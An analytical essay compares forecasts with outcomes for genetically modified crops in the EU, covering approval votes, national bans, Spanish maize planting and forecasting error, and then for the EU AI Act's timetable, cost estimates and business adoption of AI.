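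The clearest deadlock over planting came in February 2014, when ministers voted on 1507, an insect-resistant maize. The American company Pioneer had applied for its approval in 2001. Britain, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Estonia voted in favour, four countries abstained and 19 voted against. Countries' votes were weighted at the time, and the 19 opponents had 210 of the 352 votes, short of the 260 needed to reject the proposal. The decision returned to the Commission, which has never approved the crop.

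In votes on approvals, governments could not agree on whether Europe should plant a new GM crop, but in votes on bans, a large majority agreed that each country should be free to refuse one. The 2015 opt-out made that freedom law.

### Why the market stayed closed

Researchers and interest groups disagree about the causes. Their explanations are easier to compare after identifying whether each one accounts for when opposition rose, why it lasted, or why farmers had so few crops to plant.

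Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is the explanation that best fits the timing. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and the first big shipments of GM soybeans arrived that autumn. In *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, a study from France's agricultural research institute INRA, Bonny (2003) attributes much of the opposition to this coincidence and to distrust of agribusiness. Gaskell also thought that food scares had made people more careful about what they ate, because people were neutral about GM crops but opposed to GM food.

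BSE explains less about why the opposition lasted. Britain had by far the worst epidemic but was among the countries less hostile to GM food. Trust in the scientists, companies and authorities involved in biotechnology also recovered after 1999, but support for GM food rose only briefly and had fallen again by 2005. The European Commission's 2010 report concluded that the 1990s crisis of confidence had passed, but that "entrenched views about GM food" remained.

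The article in The Conversation blames environmental groups that needed a new cause and frightened the public. Shoppers had bought the tomato purée without fuss until the campaigns began, which supports this view. But Gaskell found that people worried less about environmental risks, the groups' main theme, than about food safety and the lack of choice, so they were not simply repeating the campaigners' message. Tait, who interviewed industry managers over many years, argues in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe* that the companies' own decisions gave campaigners their arguments. The companies first introduced crops that tolerated their own weedkillers, bought up seed firms and considered seeds that farmers could not save and replant. The companies expected public concern to start fading after about two years.

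Others emphasise that the first GM crops offered shoppers no benefit. In the 1999 survey, Europeans thought GM medicines useful and tolerated the risks. In 2005 they judged gene therapy risky but still wanted it encouraged. They saw risks in GM food without a benefit, and they had little reason to reconsider on price. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer cites an estimate that worldwide adoption of GM maize and soybeans would cut maize prices by at most 4.9% and soybean prices by 1.7%.

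The 2010 survey happened to test this explanation. Interviewers described two ways of making apples resist disease, both of which would reduce pesticide residues. Support was 33% for using a gene from a bacterium or an animal and 55% for using one from a wild apple. Since the benefit was the same, much of the resistance must have come from the idea of crossing species. That helps explain why promises of better GM crops made so little difference. In the 1999 survey, even among supporters of GM food, half agreed that it threatened the natural order.

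In 2003 the Commission attributed public resistance to a lack of information. The year before, an EU-funded study had found no evidence that ignorance or a wish for zero risk explained the resistance, according to Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* (2002). People took it for granted that science could not predict everything.

Tait reports that American officials suspected protectionism, but this is a weak explanation for the lack of planting. Many of the companies shut out were European, including BASF, whose potato waited thirteen years, and the Swiss firm that made Bt176. Europe also kept importing GM feed in large quantities. A narrower claim of protectionism is more plausible, because Austria and Italy were openly protecting organic farms and local specialities from a kind of farming they associated with American agribusiness.

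The think tank ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation* instead blames the law, arguing that rules singling out genetic engineering, without evidence of any special hazard, were so burdensome that they led to the collapse of agricultural biotechnology in Europe. The rules certainly raised costs, but the strictest came into force after supermarkets dropped GM ingredients and governments declared their blockade in 1999, which weakens this explanation. Tait suggests that cause and effect ran both ways. Companies at first accepted Europe's cautious rules because they expected them to reassure people, but many people seem to have concluded that anything needing so much caution must be dangerous.

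The voting rules explain why even countries with willing farmers and ministers got no new crops, which public opinion alone cannot explain. Spain's government could vote for 1507 but could not approve it alone. The rules do not explain why Romanian and Czech farmers gave up MON810, which they could legally plant. Uncertain buyers and weak pest pressure explain that better. A forecaster who expected only one of these obstacles to disappear would still have been wrong about planting.

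### Those who expected the gap to last

Gaskell forecast in 2000 that attitudes were very unlikely to change without substantial benefits for consumers and persuasive evidence of safety. Companies never sold a GM food with an obvious consumer benefit in European shops. Tait believes the evidence of safety did accumulate, but it had little effect on opinion by itself.

Bernauer (2003) went further in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, describing a "regulatory polarization" in which the EU and the United States were moving apart. He traced it to public opinion, interest groups and political institutions. His article with Erika Meins, *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003), also set out to explain why the EU restricted GM crops and required labels while the United States did neither. Prakash and Kollman (2003), in *Biopolitics in the EU and the U.S.*, asked when global trade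 brings the two sets of rules together and when it does not. None of these scholars assumed that trade would soon force Europe to adopt American practice.

Bernauer saw in 2003 that the European market for GM products had shrunk to enzymes, ingredients and feed that needed no label. He doubted that the policies then in use (consumer education by companies, ever stricter EU rules and US threats of trade disputes) would close the gap. He also described how the gap could sustain itself. A divided world market lowers the return on investment in GM crops, so companies invest less, and uncertainty over export markets makes farmers elsewhere more reluctant to plant.

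The area forecasts had no such mechanism. PG Economics assumed public hostility would delay sales and then fade, and NCFAP left it out of its estimates. Both started from the farmer's profit, which depends on pests, yields and the price of seed. Bernauer instead asked what would change the minds of the people who could stop the seed from reaching the farmer. In early 2003, polls, supermarkets and government declarations all gave him evidence on that question.

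His forecasts were less accurate outside Europe. He thought it questionable whether farmers would keep planting GM crops at the rate of 2002, when they planted 58 million hectares worldwide, and feared that the technology would stagnate or decline. The world's GM area has since more than tripled. His claim about Europe was also easier to get right than a forecast of hectares, because he gave no date or quantity. He wrote only that people would probably know in 10 to 20 years whether GM crops would go the way of nuclear power.

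## Where the forecasts went wrong, compared

Unlike Bernauer, most of the forecasters named a quantity or a date, so their errors can be compared. The table also includes a campaign group's forecast alongside the cases already described. Greenpeace's *Glyphosate-tolerant crops in the EU* (2012) summarises a study that Greenpeace commissioned from Charles Benbrook on what would happen if the EU authorised herbicide-tolerant maize, soybeans and sugar beet for planting.

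| Forecaster and year | Target date | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menrad's five-country Delphi survey, 1998 | about 2010 | food industry uses biotechnology fairly broadly | enzymes spread, engineered yeast did not | mixed | EU |
| Monsanto, annual report for 1998 | 2002 | 74 million ha of GM crops worldwide | 59 million ha | too high by a quarter | Monsanto |
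| Deutsche Bank, 1999 | 2001 | fewer than the expected 57 million ha worldwide | 52.6 million ha | right | the bank |
| DuPont spokesman, 2002 | 2007 to 2017 | EU acceptance "very doubtful" | one starch potato, for two seasons | right | DuPont |
| PG Economics, February 2003 | 2013 | insect-resistant maize on 25–30% of the EU maize area | 3.4% | 7 to 9 times too high | no sponsor named, sold to clients |
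| PG Economics, February 2003 | 2013 | ten other crops, at 5% to 50% each | none | too high | no sponsor named, sold to clients |
| Joint Research Centre, March 2003 | 2007 | 18 combinations of crop and trait on the market | 10 authorised, 1 planted | too high for planting | European Commission |
| British Strategy Unit, July 2003 | short term | weak demand limits planting | no planting | right | British government |
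| Bernauer, 2003 | 10 to 20 years | gap between the EU and the US persists | it persisted | right on Europe | academic author |
| Gianessi and colleagues at NCFAP, December 2003 | none | 9.7 million ha of nine crops, if governments allow them | under 0.15 million ha, all maize | too high if read as a prediction | Monsanto, Syngenta and two trade associations |
| Joint Research Centre, 2009 | 2015 | 122 GM events in cultivation worldwide | 49 in 2014 | 2.5 times too high | European Commission |
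| Greenpeace, 2012 | – | effects of three herbicide-tolerant crops, if the EU authorises them | no authorisation | condition not met | Greenpeace |
| Reading panel, 2015 | 2025 | average chance of 34% for each of 17 crops | none | too high | EU |

Nearly every numerical forecast of GM crops was too high. The exception was Deutsche Bank, which predicted that other people's number was too high. Industry funding can't fully explain the errors, since the European Commission paid for both Joint Research Centre forecasts and the EU funded the Reading survey. The forecasters who were right about Europe had judged whether buyers and governments would accept the crops, and none of them estimated how much area would be planted.

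### Breaking a planting forecast into steps

A forecast of planted area combines several forecasts. The EU has to authorise the crop for planting, and the national government has to leave it legal. A company has to sell varieties that suit the country, and somebody has to buy the harvest at close to the usual price. Only then does it matter how many farmers would gain by planting it. The expected share of the crop's area is

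Expected share = P(A) × P(N | A) × P(M | A and N) × S

A means that the EU authorises the crop, and N means that the national government allows it. M means that there is a market, with seed on sale and a buyer for the harvest. S is the average share of the area that farmers would plant if all three happened. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(N | A) is the chance of national permission once the EU has authorised the crop. The terms multiply because the area is zero if any step fails.

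Suppose a forecaster gave each of the three steps an even chance and expected farmers to plant 30% of the area if all three succeeded. The expected share would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.0375, or just under 4%, even though none of the three probabilities is pessimistic. PG Economics allowed for delay, but in its figures for 2013 it came close to treating all three steps as certain, so its forecast was roughly the share it expected farmers to plant if all three succeeded.

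The answer of just under 4% is close to the 3.4% that insect-resistant maize reached in 2013, but only by coincidence. MON810 already had its EU authorisation in 2003, and the 3.4% is an average over countries, whereas the 4% is an average over possible futures. If each step has an even chance, farmers plant nothing in seven futures out of eight and 30% of the area in the other, so a seed company that prepared for 4% would be preparing for an outcome that occurs in none of them.

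The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps share causes. Shoppers' hostility to GM food influenced ministers' votes in Brussels, national bans and supermarkets' buying rules. If the EU had authorised a new crop because opinion had softened, bans and boycotts would also have been less likely. In the extreme case, one cause decides all three steps. Each step still has a 50% chance, but so does the whole chain, and the expected share rises to 15%. Multiplying the three 50% figures would give a forecast four times too low.

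The steps can also work against each other. A government that can ban a crop at home has less reason to block it in Brussels. Guerrero thinks Spain probably voted for the 2015 opt-out to help new crops get approved, but so far the opt-out has not had that effect. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015) reports that eight applications for planting were before the EU in April 2015, including the renewal of MON810, and that EFSA had given a positive opinion on four. The EU had by then authorised 58 GM products for food and feed.

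Different crops failed at different steps, as the next table shows.

| Crop and place | EU authorisation | National permission | Seed and buyer | What farmers planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize, Spain | yes | yes | yes, feed makers | a third of grain maize in 2013 |
| MON810 maize, France | yes | until 2008 | yes | 21,174 ha in 2007, then none |
| MON810 maize, Romania | yes | yes | uncertain | 7,146 ha in 2008, 2 ha in 2015 |
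| Chardon LL maize, Britain | yes | agreed in principle, with conditions | Bayer withdrew | none |
| Amflora potato | yes, in 2010 | yes, in Sweden and Germany | BASF withdrew in 2012 | a few hundred ha at most |
| Maize 1507 | no, after the 2014 vote | – | – | none |
| Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape | no | – | no company applying to grow it in 2012 | none |

Authorisation applies to the whole EU, but national permission and markets differ between countries, and an EU average hides this. In 2013 Spain had just under a tenth of the grain maize area in the 15 older member states and planted a third of that area with MON810. Spain therefore accounted for 3.2 percentage points of the 3.4% average across those states, and Portugal accounted for the rest. The average was about a tenth of Spain's actual share, and the other 13 countries planted none.

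### Spain as a test

In Spain all the steps succeeded. Farmers could plant MON810 legally, companies sold it in local varieties, and feed makers bought the grain at the ordinary price. If the forecasters misjudged farmers, the error should show up there.

Gianessi and colleagues divided their estimate for insect-resistant maize among four countries. The next table compares their figures with the largest area each country ever planted. The planted areas for France and Germany come from Bertho, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), *Results from ten years of post-market environmental monitoring*, a review of MON810 by a team mostly from Monsanto.

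| Country | Estimated area (ha) | Largest area planted (ha) | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 765,000 | 21,174 in 2007 | ban from 2008 |
| Italy | 554,000 | none in the official counts | ban |
| Spain | 181,000 | 138,543 in 2013 | legal throughout |
| Germany | 99,000 | 3,173 in 2008 | ban from 2009 |

Spanish farmers planted 77% of the estimate for Spain. The other three countries, which made up 89% of the estimated total, planted almost nothing. France's legal position was less settled than the table suggests. Its highest administrative court annulled the ban in August 2013, according to EUbusiness, but too late for that year's sowing.

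The forecast percentages were also close to what happened in Spain, where the actual share was 32.6% in 2013. *Bt maize in Spain*, a study from the time, puts the country's grain maize at 485,000 hectares in 2001/02, so NCFAP's forecast works out to a share of about 37%. PG Economics expected 25–30% for the EU as a whole. These forecasters predicted the farm economics fairly well but did badly at predicting whether governments would allow the crops.

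The match depends somewhat on the year, because 2013 was Spain's peak and the share had fallen to 24% by 2024. NCFAP's estimate has no date, and the area never reached it. But an error of a quarter at the peak is small compared with errors of sevenfold or more.

*Bt maize in Spain* also explains why the area planted in Spain before 2003 was a poor guide to demand. Syngenta supplied the seed and had agreed to limit its sales, which kept the area at 20,000 to 25,000 hectares from 1998. A forecaster who thought the area was flat because farmers had lost interest would have failed to predict the growth that followed.

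### Is Spain a special case?

Spain may be a poor guide to the rest of Europe because its corn borers do unusual damage. *Managing resistance evolution to transgenic Bt maize in corn borers in Spain* (Álvarez-Alfageme, Devos and colleagues, 2021) reports that the European corn borer lives throughout the continent, but the Mediterranean corn borer lives only in the south. The insects go through one generation a year in northern countries and as many as three in Spain and Portugal. More generations mean more larvae in the stalks, so farmers gain more from the GM seed.

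Researchers have few direct measurements of corn borer pressure to compare with the planting figures. Riesgo et al. (2012) treat a high share of Bt maize as a sign of heavy pressure. That is sensible for mapping the pest, but using the same shares to prove that pests explain planting would be circular.

Differences within Spain give a better test, because farmers in every region worked under the same national law and could sell to the same kind of buyers. The first three rows of the table come from EFSA's *Assessment of the 2017 post‐market environmental monitoring report*. The last row is the national totals in Farmers Weekly minus those three rows, so it is approximate.

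| Region, 2013 | MON810 (ha) | All maize (ha) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-east (Aragon, Navarre, Catalonia) | 95,460 | 150,281 | 63.5% |
| Centre (Albacete) | 6,564 | 16,950 | 38.7% |
| South-west (Extremadura, Andalusia) | 31,058 | 113,437 | 27.4% |
| Rest of Spain | about 5,500 | about 144,000 | about 4% |

The objection has merit. In Castile and León, one of Spain's main maize regions, farmers planted about 6 hectares of GM maize that year, according to the Spanish Ministry of Agriculture's *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España* (2013), which estimates the area from the bags of seed sold. Without the north-east, Spain's share would have been about 16%.

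If all the older member states had allowed the crop and bought the harvest, and the rest of Europe had resembled Spain outside the north-east, the EU share would have been about 16%. The forecast of 25–30% is less than twice that. The actual share was 3.4%, and bans and missing buyers account for most of the nearly fivefold gap between 16% and 3.4%. Even on assumptions unfavourable to the forecasters, they misjudged farmers much less than they misjudged governments and markets.

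The rest of Europe may also have had more to gain than this calculation allows. NCFAP's figures imply that insect-resistant maize would pay on about half of Italy's maize area and two fifths of France's, both larger shares than in Spain. The estimates were industry-funded, but the only one that can be checked, Spain's, was roughly right.

Czech, Slovak and Romanian farmers stopped planting GM maize although it stayed legal, so permission was not always enough. Guerrero lists nine countries that chose not to opt out in 2015, and only Spain and Portugal still plant it. Four of the others, Ireland, Finland, Sweden and Estonia, are too cool to grow much maize, so they are weak evidence that permission is not enough.

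Even in the Ebro valley, the GM share fell from 64% of north-eastern maize in 2016 to 51.5% in 2020, according to EFSA's *Assessment of the 2020 post‐market environmental monitoring report*.

### Asking farmers about a crop they could not buy

Spain's experience tests the forecasts for only one crop. For the herbicide-tolerant crops that dominated the forecasts, the closest thing to evidence on European farmers is what they told researchers they would do. *Forecasting the Adoption of GM Oilseed Rape* (Breustedt, Müller-Scheeßel and Latacz-Lohmann, 2008) surveyed 202 German rape growers in spring 2006.

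Each farmer saw up to eight sets of three options, two GM and one conventional, and chose one for the whole of their rape area. The GM options differed in several ways:

- extra profit of €40, €70 or €100 per hectare
- the chance of having to compensate a neighbour whose crop caught GM pollen, and the size of the bill
- a wait of 8, 10 or 12 years before the farmer could go back to conventional rape
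- extra time for the first spraying
- neighbours who approved, were neutral or were hostile

Half the farmers never chose a GM option, and GM rape made up 35% of all choices. An extra €10 of profit per hectare raised the chance of a GM choice by about 3 percentage points, and hostile neighbours lowered it by about 5. A farmer therefore needed roughly €16 more profit per hectare to offset the effect of hostile neighbours. Friendly neighbours had a much smaller, positive effect.

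The researchers then simulated how many of the farmers would plant GM rape, assuming hostile neighbours and an eight-year wait. The next table gives their results as shares of the sample. The seed fee is the one that would earn a single supplier the most.

| Extra profit per hectare | Farmers, no seed fee | Rape area, no seed fee | Rape area with the supplier's best fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 6% | 37% | 22% |
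| €100 | 18% | 57% | 37% |
| €200 | 86% | 96% | 63% |

NCFAP's figures for Germany imply about €73 of extra income per hectare on roughly 27% of the country's oilseed rape. In the simulation, a gain of that size would attract 6% to 18% of farmers before any fee. They would account for 37% to 57% of the oilseed rape area, because the biggest farms were the most interested. So the forecast was plausible for a Germany that allowed the crop. The simulation can't confirm it, because the respondents had volunteered, their median farm was about twice the German average, and they answered a questionnaire with no money at stake.

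The survey complicates the formula, because neighbours' attitudes affected the share of farmers willing to plant. A hostile public could reduce planting in two ways, by delaying permission and by making willing farmers hesitate. NCFAP's method compared costs and did not account for neighbours' attitudes.

Like the earlier forecasters, Breustedt and colleagues assumed that the GM crop they studied would be launched in Europe. They described the launch of GM rape as "pending" and said that plant breeders and others were preparing for it. The EU never authorised the crop for European farms.

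### Are errors like these typical?

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about 28,000 forecasts of political and economic events he had collected from 284 experts. On average, the experts were hardly more accurate than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, and were especially poor at long-range forecasts in their own field. The consultants of 2003 also reasoned mostly from one idea, farmers' profits.

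Simply forecasting no change would have done well on GM crops in the EU too. At the start of 2003, GM maize covered about 0.5% of the EU's maize area, and farmers grew no other GM crop commercially. A forecast of no change by 2013 would have been too low for maize by about 3 percentage points, while PG Economics's forecast was too high by 22 to 27 points. For the ten other crops in PG Economics's table, a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. The same rule would have failed in Argentina and Brazil, where planting grew quickly, and it would have missed the growth in Spain.

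Technology forecasts often expect change too early. In 2002 Richard Albright checked 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967, and fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts for computing and communications were right, which Albright attributed to steady, lasting improvement in the underlying technology. GM crops improved in that way in the laboratory and in American fields, but in Europe they also needed approval by vote in Brussels, which steady improvement in yields or costs could not secure.

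Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a related error in 1974. People overestimate the chance that a chain of events will succeed because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little for the others. Each step towards a GM harvest looked likely enough on its own.

The Joint Research Centre's 2009 worldwide forecast was 2.5 times too high, while the European maize forecast was 7 to 9 times too high. Comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much of the European error was ordinary optimism, because the worldwide forecast counted products and the maize forecast measured area.

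### What a careful forecaster could have said in 2003

Knowing that almost nothing was planted makes it easy to find warnings in the record. A fair comparison uses only what people could read at the time. Franks (1999) had already argued in *The status and prospects for genetically modified crops in Europe* that the crops' prospects depended on consumer acceptance, which depended on visible benefits and confidence in the rules. By early 2003, the government declarations and supermarket policies pointed to a closed market, while the coming labelling rules pointed to new approvals.

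From these facts, a careful forecaster might have roughly estimated that MON810 had a 90% chance of staying legal and saleable in Spain, 40% in each of France and Germany, and 20% in Italy. Multiplying NCFAP's hectares by those chances gives about 620,000 hectares, or 14% of the EU's maize. That is half of what PG Economics forecast and still four times too high. But the same estimates imply about a 26% chance that Spain alone would plant the crop if each country decided independently, and a higher chance if a ban in one country encouraged others. The forecaster would have told clients that this outcome was quite possible, while none of the three published scenarios included it.

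The forecast for a crop that still needed EU authorisation should have been much lower. For herbicide-tolerant rape, suppose there was a 40% chance of authorisation, a 50% chance of national permission, and a 50% chance that seed and buyers would be available. Combined with NCFAP's own 25% share for adoption by farmers, these give an expected 2.5% of the area, compared with the published range of 20–30%. The probabilities are illustrative, but someone more hopeful about the new rules could have doubled the result and still been far below that range.

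Nobody could have known in 2003 that planting approvals would stay blocked for more than twenty years. The Commission still had the legal power to overrule national governments, as it had done in 1997. France also still allowed planting, and its 2007 harvest would have given forecasters good reason to raise their estimates for the country, but the government banned the crop before the next sowing.

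## Frontier AI in Europe: what was forecast and what has happened so far

People have been forecasting the effects of the EU's AI law since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Most of these forecasts are for dates still in the future, so the record is much shorter than the one for GM crops. The few that can already be checked concern the law's cost, how many firms would use AI, and whether American companies would keep selling their products in Europe.

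### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots fall under lighter rules, chiefly that users must be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, and the Act sets no duties for most other systems. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models, which power products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These companies must document the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. The duties start in stages between February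 2025 and August 2028. None of them requires a company to get approval before it sells a chatbot, so it answers to regulators only after launch, whereas a seed company needs an EU authorisation before anyone plants its GM crop.

Makers of high-risk systems must show that a system complies before they sell it. For most uses on the law's list, including recruitment and credit scoring, the maker checks this itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check, such as many medical devices.

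The next table compares the original timetable with the current one. It is based on the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026.

| Duty | Original start | Start now | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | February 2025 | none |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | none |
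| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 | none |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| High-risk uses on the law's list, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | not in the original law | December 2026 | – |

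The later dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The law also added the ban in the last row. The Commission counts this ban as one new practice, while *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, counts it as two.

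The delay was mainly due to a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the law, so most companies want the standards before they start work. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. The original timetable was in effect a forecast of how fast committees would work, and it was 18 months too early for the first standard.

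In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the postponement leaves most of those demands in place. In its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament also said that the main provisions stay. The new dates depend on the same standards bodies as the old ones.

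### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known forecast of the Act's effects appeared three months after the Commission proposed it. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, the Washington think tank that has also defended GM crops. According to Tech Monitor, he put the lost investment at €10.9 billion and expected compliance to cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025.

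Mueller took his main number from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners had done for the Commission. That study estimated that the Act's requirements would add 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably multiplied the 17% by all of Europe's expected AI spending, although the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The study had assumed that these would be 10% of the total, and the Commission expected 5–15%.

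If 17% of the spending comes to €31 billion, the spending is about €182 billion. The next table applies the 17% to different shares of that sum to show the size of the disagreement.

| Share of AI spending that bears the 17% cost | Whose figure | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Mueller's calculation, as CEPS reconstructs it | €31 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's share of the economy exposed to the high-risk rules | €10.9 billion |
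| 15% | Commission, upper end | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | CEPS | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | Commission, lower end | €1.6 billion |

CEPS thought even the lower figures were somewhat high, because the 17% applies in full only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Any careful developer, for example, would test its system for accuracy even if the law didn't require it.

When Tech Monitor put the Commission's objections to Mueller, he called the 10% assumption arbitrary and argued that vague definitions and the regulators' power to lengthen the list would push the share up. He had reached his 35% by adding up the output of whole sectors, such as education and health. The Commission answered that its proposal covers only particular uses within those sectors, and it was clearly right. In education, for instance, the proposal covers software that grades students or decides who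 is admitted, but not software that draws up the timetable.

Mueller and CEPS also disagreed about small firms. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for the report, Mueller warned that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. He seems to have added €330,000, the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, to €71,400 for a year's upkeep. CEPS noted that only a firm without a quality management system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less. Mueller replied that if most firms already had one, the rule would favour them over newcomers, which is a fair point about start-ups.

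His two headline numbers also seem inconsistent. If an investment loss of €10.9 billion is almost 20% of total investment, the total is about €55 billion, less than a third of the €182 billion used in the cost estimate. He may have counted a narrower kind of investment when estimating the loss.

Some who disputed the estimate were also dissatisfied with the Commission's. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* mostly explained and criticised the Commission's analysis, but also looked at Mueller's report. It covered the costs to individual organisations and left the wider economy for later.

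The five years ended in 2025 with no high-risk duties in force, so the forecast was far too high for that period. Some companies had spent money on preparing, and from 2025 they had to follow the bans and the rules on general-purpose models, but those costs cannot have come close to €31 billion. Mueller had made the forecast conditional on the law's adoption. He does not seem to have allowed for how long that would take, although Tech Monitor thought at the time that the law would not pass before 2023. It passed in 2024.

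The forecast of lost investment can't be checked, because nobody knows how much companies would have invested without the Act. Europe is behind, though. In its yearly report on the EU's digital targets, *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), the European Commission admits that European companies lag in AI research and that the EU depends on a handful of foreign suppliers for the underlying models. The causes it lists include fragmented capital markets, the small number of large technology firms and divergent national rules. It doesn't list the Act, and it has an obvious interest in leaving out its own law, but the American lead in AI began before the Act.

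A €31bn figure was still being cited after the period Mueller's estimate covered. In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for lighter rules on makers of machinery and medical devices. The figure matches Mueller's, though it may come from a different calculation.

### How many systems are high-risk

Much of the argument over cost depended on the Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Later estimates were higher. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems that companies were using or planning to use. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in that sample was between 18% and 58%. In a survey of 113 European AI start-ups in late 2022, a third expected the law to class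 their systems as high-risk.

Neither count represents AI in general. The appliedAI list consisted of business systems, including recruitment tools, which the law targets. The start-ups were guessing, and firms worried about the law may have been more likely to answer. Both counts were also based on drafts of the Act. The final version lets a maker treat a listed system as not high-risk if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task, which should lower the share. The Commission's estimate was probably somewhat too low, but there won't be a good count until makers have to enter their high-risk systems in an EU database, which most must do by December 2027.

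### How many firms use AI

In 2021 the Commission set a target for 75% of EU businesses to be using AI by 2030. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a summary of Mueller's report, noted that this could mean a tenfold increase. It predicted that the Act would slow the spread of digital technology, but gave no estimate of how much.

The Commission's own projections were also pessimistic. Digital Watch's *EU faces major AI shortfall by 2030*, apparently describing the Commission's 2023 progress report, says the EU would need almost a century to reach the target at the pace of the time. The next year's report gave a figure that can be checked: only 17% of businesses would be using AI in 2030 if current trends continued, according to the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2024 report calls for strengthened collective action* (2024). The Stack's *Less than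 a fifth of European companies will use AI by 2030* reported that an EU official called this "certainly not sufficient".

Businesses passed 17% the following year. The table sets out the figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, next to three other measures.

| Source of the figure | Who is counted | Year | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | firms with 10 or more employees | 2021 | 7.7% |
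| Eurostat | firms with 10 or more employees | 2023 | 8.1% |
| Eurostat | firms with 10 or more employees | 2024 | 13.5% |
| Eurostat | firms with 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20.0% |
| Report for Amazon Web Services | European businesses | 2023 | over a third |
| Eurobarometer | small, mid-sized and slightly larger firms | 2026 | 42% |
| Eurostat | people aged 16 to 74, generative AI only | 2025 | 32.7% |

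The Eurostat figures for firms come from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), which reported the latest release (11 December 2025). The 17% projection was wrong because it extended the trend from 2021 to 2023, which was nearly flat. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, had only just reached the public when firms answered the 2023 survey. Business use then grew by two thirds in one year and almost half in the next.

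Even with the new figures, the share in 2030 is still hard to forecast. If it keeps rising by 6.5 percentage points a year, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 52% in 2030 and the 75% target about four years later. At the average pace since 2021, it would reach only 35% in 2030. If it keeps growing by 48% a year, it will pass 75% in 2029. Such growth always slows as fewer firms are left to adopt AI, so the target still looks out of reach for 2030, but the shortfall looks much smaller than the Commission expected in 2024.

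The figures in the other rows depend heavily on the question asked. The report for Amazon, which sells AI services to businesses, gives a figure for 2023 about four times Eurostat's (Reuters, *Over a third of EU firms adopt AI*, 2024). The Eurobarometer figure combines AI with "algorithmic management", which is software that helps managers assign tasks or monitor staff and does not always use AI. Most firms that used such tools described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), which mentions high costs and a lack of skills as obstacles.

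Even the firms that Eurostat records as using AI are not all using frontier AI, since the survey counts any AI, including older image recognition. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the association of European chambers of commerce, finds that countries and sectors with more AI use tend to have higher labour productivity. The type of AI matters for judging the benefits, because the link is strongest for image recognition and process automation. The study also finds that smaller firms lag behind larger ones in every country it examined.

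The share of people who use generative tools is a better guide to the adoption of frontier AI. BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*, a repost of Eurostat's release, reports that 25.1% of people used them for personal purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education, with some people in more than one group. About 40% of those aged 16 to 24 used them for learning, according to the European Data Portal's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

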